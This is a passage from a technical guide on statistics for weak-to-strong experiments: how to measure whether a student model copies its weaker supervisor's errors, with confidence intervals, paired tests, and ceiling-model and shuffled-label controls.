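*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses a statistic called correlated wrong-answer agreement, which accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Each model answers every question five times, and each answer from one model is paired with each answer from the other. The raw rate is high if the two models often give the same wrong answer. The chance correction combines how often the two models are wrong with how tempting each wrong option is to the other models in the study.

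### Misclassification agreement

CAPA includes items that both models get right, so a change in it could come from correct or incorrect answers. Xu and colleagues propose misclassification agreement, which measures only how two models fail by applying Cohen's kappa to their answers on items both got wrong. They compare this to two pupils' wrong answers on a multiple-choice quiz. If the pupils keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous.

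The observed term is the share of these joint errors on which the models give the same answer. The expected term multiplies the two models' rates of giving each answer on the joint errors, then sums the products over all possible answers. This corrects for agreement that arises because both models happen to favour the same few answers.

If wrong answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the expected term is 25%. The table compares the three statistics for the two students on the four-choice test.

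| | Repeats 120 wrong answers | Repeats 40 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| CAPA from hard answers | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Misclassification agreement | 0.56 | −0.04 |

Misclassification agreement separates the students most clearly, but it is slightly above zero for unrelated errors when there are few possible answers. On a four-choice question, unrelated wrong answers match a third of the time and the expected term is 25%, which gives a misclassification agreement of 0.11. With three options, it is 0.25. On a two-class task, the student and supervisor always match when both are wrong, so the result is 1 for every student, or undefined if all the joint errors have the same answer.

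Misclassification agreement also needs a reasonable number of joint errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used it alongside error consistency to compare people and vision models on distorted images, and found it less informative on clear images because there were so few errors. On moderately distorted images, several models' misclassification agreement with people was close to that between people, but their error consistency with people was lower than that between people. A model can therefore make human-like mistakes without making them on the same images as people, and a student could likewise make the supervisor's kind of mistake on different items.

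This statistic also leaves out every error the student corrects. A student that has only ten joint errors with the supervisor and repeats the supervisor's answer on all ten will score higher than one that repeats it on 100 of 180 joint errors, although the first student repeats far fewer mistakes. Readers therefore also need a_W and the number of joint errors.

A high value may also be unrelated to the weak labels. Kim and colleagues compared ordinary model pairs and found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture gave the same answer more often when both were wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of their joint errors. More accurate models also matched more often, so a weak-to-strong experiment with two models from one family may start with high agreement.

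Some papers publish only confusion matrices, which count how often a model gives each answer for each true class. These do not show which items the student and supervisor both got wrong, so misclassification agreement cannot be calculated from them. Xu and colleagues propose class-level error similarity for such cases. For each true class, it compares the distributions of the two models' wrong answers, then combines the differences into a single score. The score is high if both models usually mistake bears for cats, even on different pictures.

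### Which statistic answers which question

| Question | Statistic | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the supervisor's errors does the student correct? | a_W | A student can raise it by contradicting the supervisor indiscriminately, so it needs a_R beside it |
| How much more accurate is the student where the supervisor is right? | a_R − a_W, which is kappa when the supervisor is right on half the items | Difficult items can produce a gap without any copying |
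| Do the models' errors fall on the same items more often than their accuracies imply? | Error consistency | Unequal accuracies limit it, and different wrong answers count as consistent |
| Do the models give the same answers more often than their accuracies imply? | CAPA from hard answers | Tempting wrong answers can raise it |
| How similar are the models' probabilities, after allowing for accuracy? | CAPA from probabilities | A change in confidence alters it even if no answers change |
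| When both models are wrong, do they give the same wrong answer? | Misclassification agreement | It needs more than two possible answers and enough joint errors |
| Do they share wrong answers more often than tempting options would explain? | Correlated wrong-answer agreement, corrected for chance | It needs answers from other models |
| Do they make the same kinds of mistake, if only confusion matrices are available? | Class-level error similarity | It does not show whether the mistakes were on the same items |

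## Sample size, random seeds and comparisons between supervisors

A test set that is large enough to measure overall accuracy can be too small to measure a_W, because a_W is calculated only on the items the supervisor labelled wrongly. If the supervisor is 85% accurate on 1,000 test items, there are 150 such items. If the student gets half of them right, the 95% confidence interval for a_W is about 50% ± 8 percentage points. If the same student has an a_R of 95%, the interval for its overall accuracy is only about ± 2 points.

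### How many supervisor errors a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The confidence interval then describes how much the score would vary with a different sample. The supervisor-wrong subset has n = N(1 − w) items, where N is the size of the test set, and the usual 95% interval is

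a_W ± 1.96 × √(a_W(1 − a_W) / n)

The table shows the margin on either side, in percentage points, when a_W is 50%. The margin is widest at this value.

| Test items | w = 60% | w = 70% | w = 85% | w = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| 5,000 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. A margin of 5 points requires about 385 supervisor errors. That takes about 1,300 test items if the supervisor is 70% accurate and 7,700 if it is 95% accurate.

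This formula is unreliable when the subset is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the questions and recalculates the score, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which standard software can calculate.

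Suppose a student corrects 2 of 25 supervisor errors, or 8%. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 19%, although accuracy can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 2% to 25%. If the student corrects none of the 25, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 13%. With 75 corrections out of 150, the two methods give almost the same interval.

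### Comparing two students on the same items

Suppose two students learn from the same supervisor, one with plain training and one with the confidence loss. On the supervisor's 150 errors, the first has an a_W of 40% and the second has 50%. Treating these as two separate samples gives a difference of 10 points with a margin of error of 11 points, so the students might be equally good.

But both students answered the same items, and on most of them they were both right or both wrong:

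| | Confidence loss: right | Confidence loss: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training: right | 52 | 8 |
| Plain training: wrong | 23 | 67 |

McNemar's test uses only the 31 items that one student got right and the other got wrong. If the students were equally good, each item would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 8 would happen only about 1% of the time. The second student therefore probably corrects more errors. The paired interval for the difference is 10 points, plus or minus about 7.

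Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives similar figures for HumanEval, a test with 164 coding problems. If two models' scores are treated as separate samples, they have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing their results lowers this threshold to about 8 points.

Pairing also reduces the number of items an experiment needs. An unpaired comparison needs about 385 supervisor errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%. A paired test needs about 155 if the students' results differ on a fifth of the items. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can estimate the required sample size, and its simulation option accounts for items that are hard for both models.

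The paired test should also be run on the supervisor-right subset, to check whether the student with more corrections also makes more new errors.

Evaluators often compare more than two students. Five students make ten pairs, and if the students were equally good and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one pair looked significantly different at the 0.05 level. Holm's correction lowers this chance by requiring the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first failure. *evalci* applies the correction to every comparison in the analysis, which prevents an evaluator from correcting only for those reported in the paper.

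### Items that come in groups

The methods above assume that the items are independent. If the supervisor misunderstands a passage, it may mislabel several questions about it, and the student may get all or none of them right. A subset with 150 items from 50 passages therefore contains less information than 150 unrelated items.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors. For a_W, the evaluator scores each supervisor-wrong item as 1 if the student is right and 0 if it is wrong, subtracts a_W from each score, and adds up the results within each passage. Calling the total for passage g D_g, the standard error is

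SE = √(Σ D_g²) / n

where Σ means adding over all passages. If a_W is 50% and a student gets all three items from one passage right, D_g is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. Three unrelated items would contribute only 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total. If every passage behaved like this, the 150 items would be worth only 50, and the margin would grow from 8 points to about 14.

Correcting for clustering increases the standard error more on some tests than on others. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only about 10% larger.

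The bootstrap can also handle groups by resampling them whole. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for questions that appear in several paraphrases, drawing whole questions instead of single paraphrases. In a weak-to-strong test, the steps would be:

1. Draw passages at random from the full test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
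2. Include every item from each passage, along with the supervisor's and students' answers.
3. Select the supervisor-wrong items and calculate a_W for each student, and the difference between students.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Clustered standard errors require a reasonable number of passages. In small simulated tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, while a Bayesian model that allowed each group its own difficulty gave reliable ones.

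### Intervals for error consistency

Error consistency uses the whole test set, but a few items can still change it noticeably. Klein and colleagues calculate its confidence interval with a bootstrap that draws items at random, keeping both models' results for each item together, and recalculates kappa for each sample.

They also simulated pairs of classifiers with equal accuracy and a true kappa of 0.5. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval spanned about 0.2, for example from 0.4 to 0.6. That is roughly as large as the difference between people and neural networks in an earlier vision study. The intervals were wider when the classifiers were almost always right or almost always wrong. At 95% accuracy, a standard large-sample formula gives a span of about 0.4 for 400 trials.

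When accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, the bootstrap estimates are also too low on average. For example, a supervisor that is 98% accurate will make no errors in about 13% of random samples of 100 items, and the kappas of zero from those samples pull the average down. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 trials and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

Geirhos and colleagues warn that the interval Cohen originally proposed for kappa is wrong, although many papers still use it. For 1,000 items, a later, corrected formula gives an interval of about 0.54 to 0.65 for student A's kappa of 0.60, and about 0.17 to 0.30 for student B's kappa of 0.24. With only 100 items, the two intervals would overlap slightly. In that case, the evaluator should bootstrap the difference between the kappas, keeping the supervisor's and both students' results for each item together.

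Klein and colleagues also provide a significance test that compares kappa with the values expected from independent models. With 160 items, two equally accurate models with unrelated errors would usually have a kappa between about −0.15 and 0.15. A value outside this range makes independent errors unlikely, but it does not rule out shared difficulty.

Small differences in kappa are a poor basis for ranking students. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark of 52 vision models and found that every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

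### Variation between training runs

These intervals apply to one trained supervisor and one trained student. Retraining either model with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training items, would change some of its answers.

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much results vary between training runs, using five sizes of BERT, an early language model. They pretrained each size ten times and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model differed on 7% to 9% of the items. The standard deviation of overall accuracy between runs was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

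Differences between runs on individual items cancel less completely in a small subset. Suppose two runs of a student differ on 30 of the 150 supervisor-wrong items, and each difference is equally likely to favour either run. The runs' scores would typically differ by five or six items, or almost 4 percentage points of a_W.

An evaluator who trains the student five times and tests it on the same 150 items each time should average the five results for each item, then bootstrap the 150 averages. Wang points out that using the spread of the five overall scores as the error bar leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items. If the items happen to be unusually easy, all five scores will be too high. It is also a mistake to treat five runs on 150 items as 750 independent answers.

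Averaging can make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang compared two training runs on a test with 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the difference between the runs was 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio to 3.5.

Resampling items does not fully capture variation between training runs, because one seed can shift many answers in the same direction, for example towards "positive". Evaluators should therefore also publish a_W for each run. If one training method beats another in only three runs out of five, the average difference may be due more to the seeds than to the methods.

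### Errors that another supervisor run would not make

Retraining the supervisor also changes which items belong in the supervisor-wrong subset. Some errors are stable, meaning that they appear in almost every run of the same small model, while others occur by chance in a single run.

We can estimate how common these accidents are from the variance figures in Zhong and colleagues. Their smallest model was wrong on about 26% of items. A second fine-tuning run from the same pretrained model would get about 14% of those items right. For the largest model, a second run would get about 27% of the first run's errors right.

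If an evaluator treated the second run of the smallest model as a "student", that run would have an a_W of 14%, even though it is no more capable than the first run and would make about as many new errors as corrections. A low but positive a_W is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a student has learned to avoid its supervisor's mistakes.

The effect can be larger when a capable student finds the unstable items easy. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the supervisor's behaviour falls into three groups:

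- Every run gets 650 items right.
- Every run gets 150 items wrong.
- Each run has a 25% chance of getting each of the other 200 items wrong.

One run makes about 200 errors, of which 150 are stable and 50 vary by chance between runs. Suppose the student is right on 30% of the stable errors and 80% of the unstable ones, regardless of which unstable items a run gets wrong. The table shows what happens when the evaluator keeps only the items that several runs all got wrong.

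| Supervisor runs | Items all runs got wrong | Share that are stable errors | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 75% | 42.5% |
| 2 | about 163 | 92% | 33.8% |
| 3 | about 153 | 98% | 31.0% |

The student's answers are the same in every row. Its a_W of 42.5% on the errors from one supervisor run combines a much lower accuracy on mistakes that persist across runs with a high accuracy on mistakes that are accidents of that run.

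With more runs, the evaluator can calculate how often the supervisor gets each item wrong and plot the student's accuracy against that rate. Zhong and colleagues did the equivalent with their 50 runs per model. The models got most items either right in every run or wrong in every run, but they got a sizeable share right in only some runs.

The main a_W should still use the errors of the supervisor run that labelled the student's training data, but the evaluator can also report a_W separately for errors that other supervisor runs repeat and for errors they don't. This requires retraining only the supervisor, which takes less compute than retraining the student.

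### Comparing students of different supervisors

A more accurate supervisor makes fewer errors, and those that remain tend to be on harder items. This can lower a_W even if the student's answers do not change.

In the example below, two supervisors take the same 1,000-item test. The weaker one is 66% accurate and the better one 85%. Within each difficulty group, the student is equally accurate on all items, whichever supervisor got them wrong.

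| Difficulty | Items | Weaker supervisor's errors | Better supervisor's errors | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 100 | 10 | 98% |
| Medium | 300 | 120 | 30 | 90% |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 110 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 150 | 88% |

The same student answers give an a_W of 82% on the weaker supervisor's errors and 69% on the better supervisor's errors. Hard items make up 35% of the first subset and 73% of the second. If these figures came from two students, one trained by each supervisor, a reader might conclude that better supervisors are easier to imitate.

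Real errors follow difficulty less neatly than this. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to do similarly on individual questions, which suggests that supervisors at the same level will miss many of the same items. But a better model also misses some items that a weaker model gets right. After allowing for random variation between runs, Zhong and colleagues found that their largest model was less accurate than their smallest on at least 4% of items, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. a_W will therefore probably change in the expected direction, but the evaluator has to check how the subset has changed.

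The simplest remedy is to compare students trained on the same supervisor's labels. The test items that the supervisor labelled wrongly are then the same for every student, so their difficulty can't explain a difference in accuracy between students. The original weak-to-strong experiments compared students of different sizes under each supervisor, so a change in these items does not explain why larger students repeated fewer errors.

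Some experiments vary the supervisor, for example to find out whether students copy more from better supervisors. The evaluator can then score every student on the items that all the supervisors got wrong, which makes a paired test possible again. In the example above, if the two supervisors' errors were independent within each difficulty group, they would share about 80 errors. The student would be right on 65% of those, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

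Each extra supervisor makes this shared subset smaller and usually harder. The subset also leaves out errors that only one supervisor makes, which might be the errors its student is most likely to have learned. On a task with several possible wrong answers, the supervisors may have given different ones, so the evaluator has to compare each student's answer with its own supervisor's.

The evaluator should report the result on shared errors beside each student's a_W on its own supervisor's errors. To get a confidence interval for the difference between two students' a_W values, the evaluator can bootstrap the full test set and reselect the subset of each supervisor's errors in every sample. An ordinary paired test would not work because some items belong to only one subset, and treating the subsets as independent samples would ignore the items they share.

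## Telling copied errors from items that are hard for both models

A student that repeats its supervisor's error may have learned it from the weak labels, or the item may be hard for both models. Burns and colleagues graphed student-supervisor agreement separately for items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong. Commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk on the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed about which explanation applied to those graphs.

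One commenter made a rough estimate from the graphs. The supervisor was right on about 60% of the items, and the student agreed with it on about 90% of those and about 70% of the rest. The student was therefore wrong on 34% of all items, made up of 6% where the supervisor was right (10% of 60%) and 28% where the supervisor was also wrong (70% of 40%). The commenter attributed the entire 28% to the student learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes, and concluded that this was already the main limit on the student's performance.

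A reply pointed out that this assumes the student would otherwise have got all those items right. Some items are hard, and the two models share traits, so their errors would overlap even if both had trained on reference labels. When the student is about the same size as its supervisor, a ceiling model would perform much like the supervisor, so the weak labels can explain almost none of the shared errors. The graphs did not include the ceiling model, so they could not show how many of the errors the student had learned.

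The estimate was right about where the errors fell. More than 80% of the student's errors were on the 40% of items that the supervisor got wrong. The student's accuracy on those items was 30%, which is worse than guessing, so its errors there made up 28% of the whole test. Guessing would account for 20 of those 28 percentage points, but the other 8 could come from misleading items, the weak labels, or both.

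The reply was right that the 28 points include errors the student would have made anyway, but this does not make the copied share small. The ceiling model's overall accuracy, which Burns and colleagues graphed separately, limits how many errors it can share with the supervisor. If that accuracy were 85%, for example, the ceiling model would have to be right on at least 62.5% of the items the supervisor labelled wrongly, because a perfect score on the other items would contribute only 60 points. It could then share at most 15 points of error with the supervisor, so at least 13 of the student's 28 points would need another explanation.

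Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors, and another commenter argued from this that imitation becomes less of a problem with size. But larger ceiling models also make fewer errors. Suppose a small student repeats 85% of the supervisor's errors and a large one repeats 70%, while ceiling models of the same sizes make 85% and 45% of those errors. The gap between student and ceiling model is then 0 points at the small size and 25 points at the large size, even though the large student repeats fewer errors.

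### Scoring the ceiling model on the same items

The reply suggests a straightforward control:

1. Train the ceiling model on the student's training items, keeping every setting except the labels the same.
2. Score the student and the ceiling model on the same supervisor-wrong subset.
3. Subtract the ceiling model's error rate from the student's. The difference is the student's excess error.

For example, suppose the ceiling model gets 55% of the supervisor-wrong items right (an invented figure) and the student gets 30% (the LessWrong estimate). These items make up 40% of the test set, so the ceiling model's errors on them amount to 18% of all test items and the student's to 28%. About 18 of the student's 28 percentage points would probably have occurred even with correct training labels, and the other 10 are excess.

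An item-by-item comparison gives more detail. With 1,000 test items, the 400 supervisor-wrong items might divide like this:

| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 100 | 20 |
| Student wrong | 120 | 160 |

The student fails on 120 items that the ceiling model gets right, but it also gets 20 right that the ceiling model misses. It therefore makes 100 more errors than the ceiling model, or 10% of the test set.

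Retraining alone changes some answers, so the 120 should not all be counted as copied errors. Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of predictions changed when they fine-tuned the same model on a different random half of the training data with reference labels. On average, these changes are as likely to help as to hurt, so they should roughly cancel in the net figure. Training two or three ceiling models would show how many of the 120 differences come from ordinary variation between runs.

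### An experiment with 12 pairs of models

Goel and colleagues divided their test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right, so this control can be applied to real results. They used four supervisors with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion, all from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi model families. (Their list of models includes the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, but their results are for the 3-billion version.) They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the original text datasets, 180 runs in total.

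Each dataset had 10,000 training items, 1,000 validation items and 5,000 test items. They split the training items at random between supervisor and student. They used EleutherAI's code and trained the students with the confidence loss. They also measured each student before weak-to-strong training, when it had only a newly trained classifier on top of the pretrained model.

| | Average accuracy |
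|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% |
| Items that the supervisor or the ceiling model got right | 89.2% |

The last row shows that the ceiling model's accuracy is not a strict upper limit. The supervisor was right on about 3% of items that the ceiling model got wrong, so a student that combined the two models' correct answers could score higher than either.

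#### Four groups of test items

These averages also give the approximate size of each group. The supervisor's and ceiling model's accuracies add up to 165.5%, and at least one of them was right on 89.2% of items, so both were right on 76.3%. The table shows how often the student was right in each group, averaged over the 12 pairs.

| | Share of test items | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.3% | 97.2% |
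| Only the ceiling model right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor right | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Both wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% |

Goel and colleagues use the 71.9% as evidence of elicitation, meaning that training brought out knowledge the strong model already had. The supervisor was wrong on these items, so the student could not have copied the right answers from it. They attribute the 42.2% to what they call complementary knowledge transfer, in which the student learns something from the supervisor that the ceiling model did not know.

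They suggest that much of the 12.2% in the last row comes from the same variation between training runs, because changing a wrong answer on a two-class task always makes it right. Chance could also explain some of the 42.2%, but probably not most of it.

The second and fourth rows together make up the supervisor-wrong subset, about 20.8% of the test set. The ceiling model was right on about 48% of this subset, and the student on about 41%. The student and supervisor were therefore both wrong on about 12.3% of the whole test set, and the ceiling model and supervisor on 10.8%. Most of the errors the student shared with the supervisor were thus on the kind of item that the strong model would often get wrong even with correct labels. The student's excess over the ceiling model was only about 1.5 percentage points.

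This estimate is rough because it combines averages from datasets with different error rates. The same method gives an overall student accuracy of 83.9%, above the reported 82.5%. If the whole difference came from the supervisor-wrong subset, a_W would be about 34% and the excess about 3 points. The ceiling model's errors would still account for almost four-fifths of the shared errors.

The result may not apply to other weak-to-strong experiments. The confidence loss reduces imitation, so plain training might have produced more copied errors. The students were also only a few times larger than their supervisors, while some of the original OpenAI experiments had much larger size gaps. A wider gap usually means a better ceiling model, which leaves more room for excess errors.

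The choice of training data could also have made the excess look smaller. Goel and colleagues trained the ceiling model on the supervisor's half of the data so that they could also test it on the student's half. Two models trained on the same items and reference labels may share errors that come from that sample. A ceiling model trained on the student's half might get more of the supervisor-wrong items right.

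#### Following the supervisor when it is right and when it is wrong

When the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree on a two-class task, the student's answer must match one of theirs. On average, students gave the supervisor's answer on 42% of these items when the supervisor was right and 28% when the supervisor was wrong. The two rates would be the same if students copied the supervisor equally often whether it was right or wrong, so these students were somewhat selective.

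The averages for each student suggest that learning more from the supervisor comes at a cost:

| Student | Gives the supervisor's answer when only the supervisor is right | Gives the supervisor's answer when only the ceiling model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 26% |

The student that learned the most correct answers from its supervisors also repeated the most supervisor errors that its ceiling model did not make. The order of the students was almost the same under each of the four supervisors, although three students are too few to establish a general rule. Students did not clearly copy more from a supervisor in their own model family.

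The students followed their supervisors more closely on training items than on test items. When only the ceiling model was right, the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer on about 44% of training items and 28% of test items. When only the supervisor was right, they gave its answer on 59% of training items and 42% of test items.

#### Overlap before training

Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity between the supervisor and the student before weak-to-strong training predicts how much the student improves. They measured similarity on the validation set with CAPA, which compares the models' answers after allowing for accuracy. They defined the gain as the student's test accuracy after training minus its accuracy before, so unlike PGR, it does not depend on the supervisor's accuracy or the ceiling.

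Students gained less on tasks where they were already similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. This may be partly because a student that has not yet learned a task is mostly guessing, so its errors barely overlap with the supervisor's and it has much room to improve. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the initial student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, and similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in the gains.

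The smaller correlation was still statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the 180 runs contain less information than 180 independent observations would, because similarity depended mostly on the dataset and varied little between pairs of models on the same dataset. If there were only 15 independent observations, one per dataset, a correlation of −0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.2. Goel and colleagues also note that they have not shown causation, which would require making two models less similar without making either less capable.

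The researchers excluded three additional supervisors in their initial runs from the analysis because these supervisors were less accurate than the initial students on some tasks, and training on their labels made the students worse. They also dropped HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning dataset, because the models often scored below 60%. The main results therefore provide little evidence about harmful supervision, where copied errors may matter most.

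Measuring the student before training is still a useful check, because any errors it shares with the supervisor at that point cannot come from the weak labels. For example, if error consistency with the supervisor is 0.50 before training and 0.52 afterwards, the second figure is poor evidence of copying. However, the shared errors may not be the same ones before and after training, so the evaluator should also check how many of the later ones were already present.

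### What the ceiling model misses

The excess over the ceiling model can include errors other than copied ones, so it is not an exact count of copied errors. Wrong labels can make a student less accurate even if it learns no pattern in them, because they give it less reliable information about the task. A student that has learned the task poorly will probably also do worse than the ceiling model on the supervisor-right subset, so its accuracy there gives some indication of this general damage. But those items are usually easier, so the accuracy gap there may understate the damage.

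The comparison can also miss copying. On a hard item, the ceiling model might guess wrong while the student gets it wrong because it learned the supervisor's mistake. On a two-class task, both models then give the same wrong answer, so the comparison counts the student's error as one that would have happened anyway.

Tasks with more possible answers can reveal some of this copying. In chess, the evaluator can measure how often each model gives the supervisor's particular wrong move. If the student does so on 30% of the supervisor-wrong puzzles and the ceiling model on 12%, the 18-point difference includes puzzles that both models got wrong with different moves. The 12% is a baseline for how often a model of this size chooses those moves without training on the supervisor's labels.

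The ceiling model may also learn something from the reference labels that the student had no way to learn. Suppose the annotators marked all mixed film reviews as negative. The ceiling model could learn this convention from its labels, while a student whose supervisor never learned it would have to guess. The student would then make extra errors on mixed reviews because it lacked this information, even if it copied none of the supervisor's errors.

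### Randomly flipped labels

As a control for copying, the evaluator can train another copy of the strong model on reference labels with random errors. This separates the general damage that wrong labels cause from the effect of learning the supervisor's pattern of errors. The share of wrong labels should match the supervisor's error rate on the student's training items. Burns and colleagues made labels like these for another purpose.

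The two sets of labels should differ only in which items are wrong. If the supervisor mislabels 40% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones, flipping 25% of the labels in each class would remove its bias towards "positive" as well as its pattern of errors. Soft labels raise a similar problem, because an uncertain wrong label has less effect on training than a confident one.

Shuffling the weak labels solves both problems. The evaluator groups the training items by their true class, then randomly reassigns the supervisor's probabilities among the items in each group. If the supervisor gave one negative review a 90% probability of being positive, a randomly chosen negative review now gets that probability. The number of errors in each class and the supervisor's confidence in them stay the same, but the errors no longer depend on what the reviews say.

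Suppose the student trained on shuffled labels gets 50% of the original supervisor-wrong subset right. Continuing the invented example, with a subset that makes up 40% of the test set, the results are:

| Training labels | Accuracy on supervisor-wrong items | Errors on those items, as a share of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 55% | 18% |
| Shuffled weak labels | 50% | 20% |
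| Weak labels | 30% | 28% |

Two of the 10 points of excess error also appear when the wrong labels follow no pattern. The other eight depend on which training items the supervisor labelled wrongly.

Those 8 points may still include errors that the student did not copy. A real supervisor makes more mistakes on hard items, while shuffling spreads the mistakes evenly. For example, a supervisor that is 60% accurate overall might do no better than chance on questions about obscure history. Its labels would give the student almost no useful training on those questions, while the shuffled labels would still be right about 60% of the time. The student trained on the real labels could then do worse on obscure history than the one trained on shuffled labels, without having learned any particular mistake.

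A stricter version shuffles labels only among items of the same class and similar difficulty. This leaves as many wrong labels on the hard items as before but breaks the link between the errors and the items' other features. Burns and colleagues made a more extreme set of labels by flipping the labels of items on which the ceiling model was least confident. This concentrates errors on items that are hard for the strong model, which may not be the ones that are hard for the supervisor.

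### A second supervisor with the same accuracy

A more direct check is to train a second student on a different supervisor's labels and test both students on the items that only the first supervisor labelled wrongly. Because both students answer the same items, item difficulty cannot explain a gap in their accuracy.

Suppose supervisors A and B are each right on 700 of 1,000 test items. They share 180 errors, and each makes another 120 that the other does not. The students' accuracies might be:

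| | 120 errors that only A made | 120 errors that only B made |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained by A | 60% | 78% |
| Student trained by B | 80% | 58% |

Each student scores 20 points lower than the other on the items its own supervisor labelled wrongly. If student A were simply weaker, it would score lower in both columns. A result like this is good evidence that each student learned something specific to its supervisor.

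The 20-point gap includes two effects. Student A may have learned A's mistakes, while student B may have learned the correct answers from B, which labelled these test items, and probably similar training items, correctly. A ceiling model can help distinguish the two effects. If it gets 81% of A's separate errors right, then student B's 80% is close to normal for a strong model, and most of the gap comes from student A doing worse.

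If the second supervisor, B, is the same small model as A with a different random seed, the errors that only A makes will mostly be accidents of one training run. They may have no pattern for a student to learn, so the test could find no difference even if student A copies all of A's systematic errors. A model from another family is more likely to have systematic errors of its own. The two supervisors should also have similar accuracy on each class and kind of question, because equal overall accuracy can hide large differences.

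This control cannot detect copying of errors that both supervisors make, so a negative result is less informative than a positive one. In the example, both supervisors make 180 of A's 300 errors, and these may include the most systematic ones. If both supervisors take sarcasm literally, both students may learn to do the same, and comparing them will not reveal it.

The test also uses fewer items. If the students' results differ on 36 of the 120 errors that only A made, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference is about ±9 points. Training several students on each supervisor's labels would make the comparison more reliable.

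### Comparing items of similar difficulty

An evaluator without the resources for more training runs can compare the student's accuracy on supervisor-right and supervisor-wrong items of similar difficulty. Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently gets it right after training on reference labels, where "consistently" means that all larger models get it right too.

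Suppose four models are ordered from smallest to largest. If the first, third and fourth are right and the second is wrong, the third model sets the item's difficulty. The first model's correct answer does not count, because a larger model got the item wrong. Burns and colleagues used this measure to choose training items, but it also works for test items, as long as none of the models trained on them.

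In this invented example, the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 items:

| Difficulty | Supervisor-right items | Student accuracy | Supervisor-wrong items | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 98% | 50 | 90% |
| Medium | 180 | 90% | 120 | 70% |
| Hard | 70 | 70% | 130 | 40% |
| Total | 700 | 93% | 300 | 60% |

The overall gap between the two subsets is about 33 points, but the supervisor-wrong subset contains many more hard items. To correct for this, the evaluator can average the student's accuracies on supervisor-right items using the mix of difficulty in the supervisor-wrong subset:

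(50 × 98% + 120 × 90% + 130 × 70%) / 300 ≈ 83%

The remaining gap is 83% − 60%, or about 22 points before rounding. Differences in difficulty therefore explain about a third of the original gap. The evaluator could also pair each supervisor-wrong item with a supervisor-right item of the same difficulty. But this dataset has only 70 hard supervisor-right items for 130 hard supervisor-wrong ones, so the evaluator would have to drop some supervisor-wrong items or reuse some supervisor-right ones.

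The remaining 22 points may not be copied errors. Each level covers a range of difficulty, and the items the supervisor got wrong are probably among the harder ones in that range. Using more levels would reduce this problem but leave fewer items in each. Two items can also be equally hard for different reasons. A long review and a sarcastic one might need a model of the same size to label them correctly, but perhaps only the sarcastic one would lead the student and supervisor to the same mistake.

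#### When the supervisor helps define difficulty

The supervisor is usually a small model trained on reference labels, so it might seem like an obvious choice for the smallest model in the difficulty scale. This makes part of the comparison circular. With four models and the supervisor as the smallest, the definition produces the following levels:

- **Lowest level:** The supervisor got every item right, because all four models have to be right.
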